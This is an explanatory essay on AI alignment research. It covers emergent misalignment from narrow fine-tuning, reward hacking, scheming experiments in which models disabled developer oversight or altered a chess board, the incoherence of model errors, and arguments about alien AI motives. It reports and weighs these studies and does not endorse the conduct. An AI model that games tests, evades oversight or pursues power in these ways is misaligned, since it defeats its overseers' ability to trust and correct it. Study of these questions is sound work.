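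Some readers objected that Amodei had learned the wrong lesson from current models. They said that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, which people can observe in markets, biology and war without studying any AI. Today's models may be both mild and fairly weak because they do little long-range planning of their own. If so, they will stop being mild once they become more capable. Byrnes similarly predicts that imitation can't take AI far beyond what people already know.

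A defender of Amodei answered with the example of an agent that writes software. The agent might understand that controlling the world would make its program more likely to be finished. But training has shaped it to write code, and it doesn't aim to maximise the probability that the code exists. It resembles a person who can find no fault in an argument for seizing power but isn't moved by it. Experts in established fields often work like this, recognising a good move from long practice without calculating its consequences. The defender admitted that people could not have landed on the Moon by habit.

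The critics' best reply is that somebody else could then, with little extra effort, build a stronger system that does plan in the dangerous way. That may be true, but it is a prediction about competition between developers, and it could hold even if Amodei is right about his own company's models. His argument also assumes that powerful AI will probably be similar in form to today's language models, and the evidence from personas weakens as designs move away from that form. The mildness of current models is at least a reasonable starting point for predicting how a direct successor trained on the same text will behave, but it is weak evidence about a system trained without human text.

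### One bad habit and a changed character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

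The effect doesn't depend on code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in the open model Llama-3.3-70B after researchers trained it on risky financial data. They then tried to repair the damage in two slightly different ways, both of which added a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty, taken from the model before the bad training.

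| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Score on a test of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the financial training | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After it | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| After it, with the honesty pattern (first way) | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| After it, with the honesty pattern (second way) | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Financial training changed far more than the model's financial advice, as the persona account predicts. But the repair made the model more honest than it had ever been and still left more than a fifth of its answers misaligned. If the model had simply swapped a good character for a bad one, we would expect the repair to restore its good traits together. These traits seem to be partly separate, as they are in people, who can be both truthful and cruel.

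Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would get bad answers afterward. The researchers also varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Both results fit the idea that the bad character was largely available before the narrow training and that the training made it easy to adopt.

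More direct evidence for this comes from inside GPT-4o. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity that grows stronger in versions of the model with emergent misalignment. During pretraining, the same pattern is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers could increase or reduce the model's bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern.

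A programmer who spends a month writing careless code doesn't start wanting to rule the world. The change in the model looks less like a person's moral decline than like the conclusion a stranger might draw about that person. In another example from Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to state that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. Learning old bird names doesn't change a person's beliefs about geography, but a writer who uses those names probably lived long ago. The experiments suggest that the model draws on how traits go together in human writing. To predict the results of training, it may therefore be more useful to know what readers infer about a character than to know how upbringing changes a real child.

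In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking under conditions closer to ordinary AI development. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. For example, it might write a program that shuts itself down before any test can fail. According to Amodei, the researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments that allowed cheating and that Anthropic had used to train its real models. After Claude learned to cheat, Amodei says, it decided that it must be a "bad person" and began behaving destructively in other ways too.

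Anthropic's remedy is to tell the model to cheat whenever it can, because this helps the company understand its training environments. The model still cheats in training, but its wider behaviour stays good. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully. Similarly, when researchers trained a model on Betley's insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly misaligned. This result is the unchanged 1 per cent in the calculation above.

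The persona account is not the only possible explanation. A model might instead learn to cheat when its instructions contain a particular sentence, which would also stop the cheating from spreading. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experiment with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. During training, the researchers added a sentence saying that the test would pass perfectly if the model did the task without errors. Both models exploited a loophole almost every time when the sentence was present, and almost never after the researchers removed it. The experiment measured only cheating, so it doesn't show whether the models' characters were any better. But a habit tied so closely to one sentence looks more like a response to a learned cue than an actor's understanding of a role.

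Marks and colleagues hold that a model can learn about the Assistant from plain statements as well as from examples. They cite a model that replied in German after training on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin does so. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a result that fits this persona account less well. Researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and then on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass by cheating. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

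Perhaps the model learned what the documents said without applying it to its own case. Similarly, a student might read a hundred essays defending cheating and still feel like a cheat in the exam, but wouldn't feel that way if the examiner had given permission. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that a model will draw the same inference about its character as they would.

### Consistent goals or a hot mess

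Amodei's evil mastermind and the pessimists' maximiser both consistently pursue something bad. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail that way or by doing things that serve no goal.

The study splits a model's errors into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the target and the model's average result, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Suppose a café orders 100 loaves a day. A baker who always delivers 110 has a squared error of 10² = 100, all of it from bias. A second baker, who delivers 90 or 110 at random, also has an average squared error of 100, but it all comes from variance because his average delivery is right. A third baker, who delivers 100 or 120 at random, averages 110, so her total of 200 is 100 from bias and 100 from variance. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share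 of the total that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first baker, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally ran each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance between runs. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance again accounted for a larger share of the errors in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones. Claude Sonnet 4 gave one question about being disconnected a different answer almost every time.

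Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, variance accounted for a smaller share of their error than in smaller models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Combining several attempts or allowing the models more reasoning reduced incoherence. The researchers conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

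People seem to have the same tendency, at least in the judgment of others. In an earlier survey included in the study, one group ranked various people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. These rankings are based on impressions, however, and a clever person's goals may be harder for others to make out.

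The experiments are good evidence against picturing current models as tireless maximisers, but the conclusion about the future goes beyond what they show. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise even when both kinds of error fall. Suppose bias contributes 8 to a model's total error and variance contributes 2. If a better model reduces each contribution to 1, incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Varied results can also come from a steady aim, as when a burglar who wants the silver tries the door one night and the window the next. Most of the tests had correct answers, and a wrong answer to a chemistry question usually reflects ignorance rather than a goal.

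Inconsistency also offers limited protection when a model can do harm by acting ruthlessly in only a few runs, although its instances in those runs would be less likely to cooperate over months than copies that all shared one determined character. All the models in the study date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and Amodei expects long-term coherence to increase as systems take on longer tasks.

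### The risk of reading in human motives

If AI assistants enact human-like characters, people may be too quick to explain whatever they do by human motives. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against this in *Lessons from a Chimp*, using the example of several researchers who tried to teach apes to use language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many people thought humans would soon be able to talk with apes.

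Herbert Terrace, who had shared these hopes, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly giving Nim cues. In his longest utterance, Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. Nim may have learned only that signing a lot brought food sooner. The earlier researchers had lived with their animals and recorded the most impressive moments, but had not asked what a simpler explanation would predict.

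Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see similar habits in research on scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that developers didn't intend. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They then let it discover that its developers wanted something different and that it could disable their oversight, which it sometimes did. This could be described as defying its developers or as following an emphatic instruction. In another experiment, models playing chess against a much stronger program occasionally altered the board, especially when the researchers had said that normal play couldn't win. Such results show that a model can misbehave, but they are weaker evidence that it tends to do so when nobody has pushed it.

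They say they want stricter methods because the risk of scheming deserves serious attention, and they give reasons why it is possible, including that models can copy the schemes people have written about. Their warning also applies to comforting stories, since the claim that "Claude is kind" goes beyond the evidence in much the same way as the claim that "Claude is plotting".

By their standards, the blazer and the paperclips are anecdotes. The experiment with requested and unrequested insecure code is much better evidence, because the code was the same and only the request changed. Amodei's remark that Claude decided it was a bad person is still an interpretation, and it goes beyond the finding that the cheating spread under one instruction and not under another.

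The same caution would apply if AI agents did serious damage. Suppose that agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into another company's computers. They might have wanted only to find out how the test was scored, even if people saw hatred or a love of power in what they did. A strong interest in the score and too little concern about whose systems they entered would be enough to explain the break-in.

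### Whether more reinforcement learning weakens the resemblance

Reinforcement learning can produce skilled agents that are not based on human characters. Programs that started from random settings and played only against themselves have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. As developers add more reinforcement learning to language models, what the models learned from human writing might matter less.

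Marks and colleagues give two reasons why it has survived so far. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. The evidence they cite for this is divided. In one study, models struggled to learn secret codes that were rare in their pretraining text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second, a network trained to hold helpful conversations can do so most easily by reusing the characters it learned in pretraining, as evolution reused the bones of one ancestral forelimb for wings and flippers.

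They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, since more training gives a network more chances to learn something new. The second would weaken if developers trained models for work that no human character does, such as directly running hundreds of factories or perceiving genetic data as a built-in sense. They report that the persona account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is the impression of people who work with the models every day and are employed by the company that makes them. Comparing the same model after different amounts of reinforcement learning would provide better evidence.

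Some evidence suggests that post-training already affects more than the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide Claude's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle of a kind Claude prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, not write the Assistant's reply. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many such messages, the version without post-training usually gave heads and tails about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected the model's prediction of the coin flip. This could mean that the network itself has acquired the preferences, or only that the character's traits also affect text the model writes for others.

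A system could also pursue a goal that none of its personas has. Suppose developers reward an assistant for keeping users talking. The network might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems to lose interest. Each persona could be sincere and have no wish to hold anyone's attention, but the system as a whole would still pursue attention effectively. A psychologist who interviewed each persona would find no sign of this goal. Marks and colleagues think such a mechanism would probably be simple and its aim easy to guess from the training, but nobody has shown that this must be true.

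Language models may also become less humanlike even if training methods stay the same. New models learn partly from text by and about earlier AI assistants, so each generation has more AI characters to imitate. Models already differ from people in some ways. GPT-5 kept brewing the same easy potion where people went on to learn others, and the models that Köbis and colleagues tested were more likely than people to obey instructions to cheat. Human writing does include obedient assistants, but they aren't typical of people in general.

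### Safe motives that are not human

Much of this discussion assumes that human-like motives would be safer than strange ones. Carlsmith questions this assumption in a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but would lead to catastrophe in a very powerful system.

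Carlsmith is not sure that the drives will be so strange. Natural selection could not have given early humans a motive to pursue genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in training, so those concepts are available when developers start to shape the models' motives. He admits that an AI could understand the concepts without caring about them. He also complains that pessimists count every incident of bizarre AI behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't count the many unremarkable conversations as evidence that it is easier than they thought.

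In his main argument, Carlsmith accepts that an AI's drives may be alien. An AI running the world according to its own long-term goals would need those goals to be almost exactly right, and he agrees that current methods can't achieve that. But he doesn't think anyone should be building such an AI. He wants systems that follow instructions safely, which depends mostly on whether they are inhibited from actions such as seizing power or escaping control when they have the opportunity. An agent might refuse to deceive its operators for reasons that no human would recognise, and the refusal would protect them just as well.

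He compares this with image classifiers, programs that label what a photograph shows. They don't see as people do, and someone can alter a picture to fool them without fooling a person. Yet many are reliable enough for practical use, even with pictures unlike those in their training. Their strangeness means they will get some pictures wrong, but not necessarily the ones that matter. Similarly, an AI with alien motives would behave oddly in some situations, but it would be dangerous only if it could do great harm in some of those situations and its odd behaviour took a catastrophic form.

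The comparison with image classifiers is a useful correction to the idea that any flaw in an AI's motives is fatal, but it may understate the risk from AI agents in two ways. An agent that plans may search until it finds an action to which its inhibitions don't apply, whereas a classifier doesn't search for pictures that confuse it. An agent may also need a much lower error rate. A classifier that gets 99.9 per cent of its pictures right is excellent, but an agent that refused each of 10,000 separate opportunities to seize dangerous power with a probability of 99.9 per cent would almost certainly accept at least one, and about ten on average. If it refused each with a probability of 99.9999 per cent, the chance of even one acceptance would be about 1 per cent. Human-like motives would have to meet the same standard, and the people who turned a dial towards profit in the die-roll experiment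 fell far short of it.

Carlsmith also has serious reservations. He expects that an agent's inhibitions may not block every route to power, and his argument does not cover an AI that pretends to have good motives during training. He thinks strange motives make both failures harder to prevent, because people will find it harder to predict how an alien aversion applies to a new case. Human-like motives would then be useful mainly because they make behaviour easier to predict. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with strange drives to turn down power. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he shares their alarm that anyone might have to try it. He wants developers who do rely on it to move quickly to a safer arrangement.
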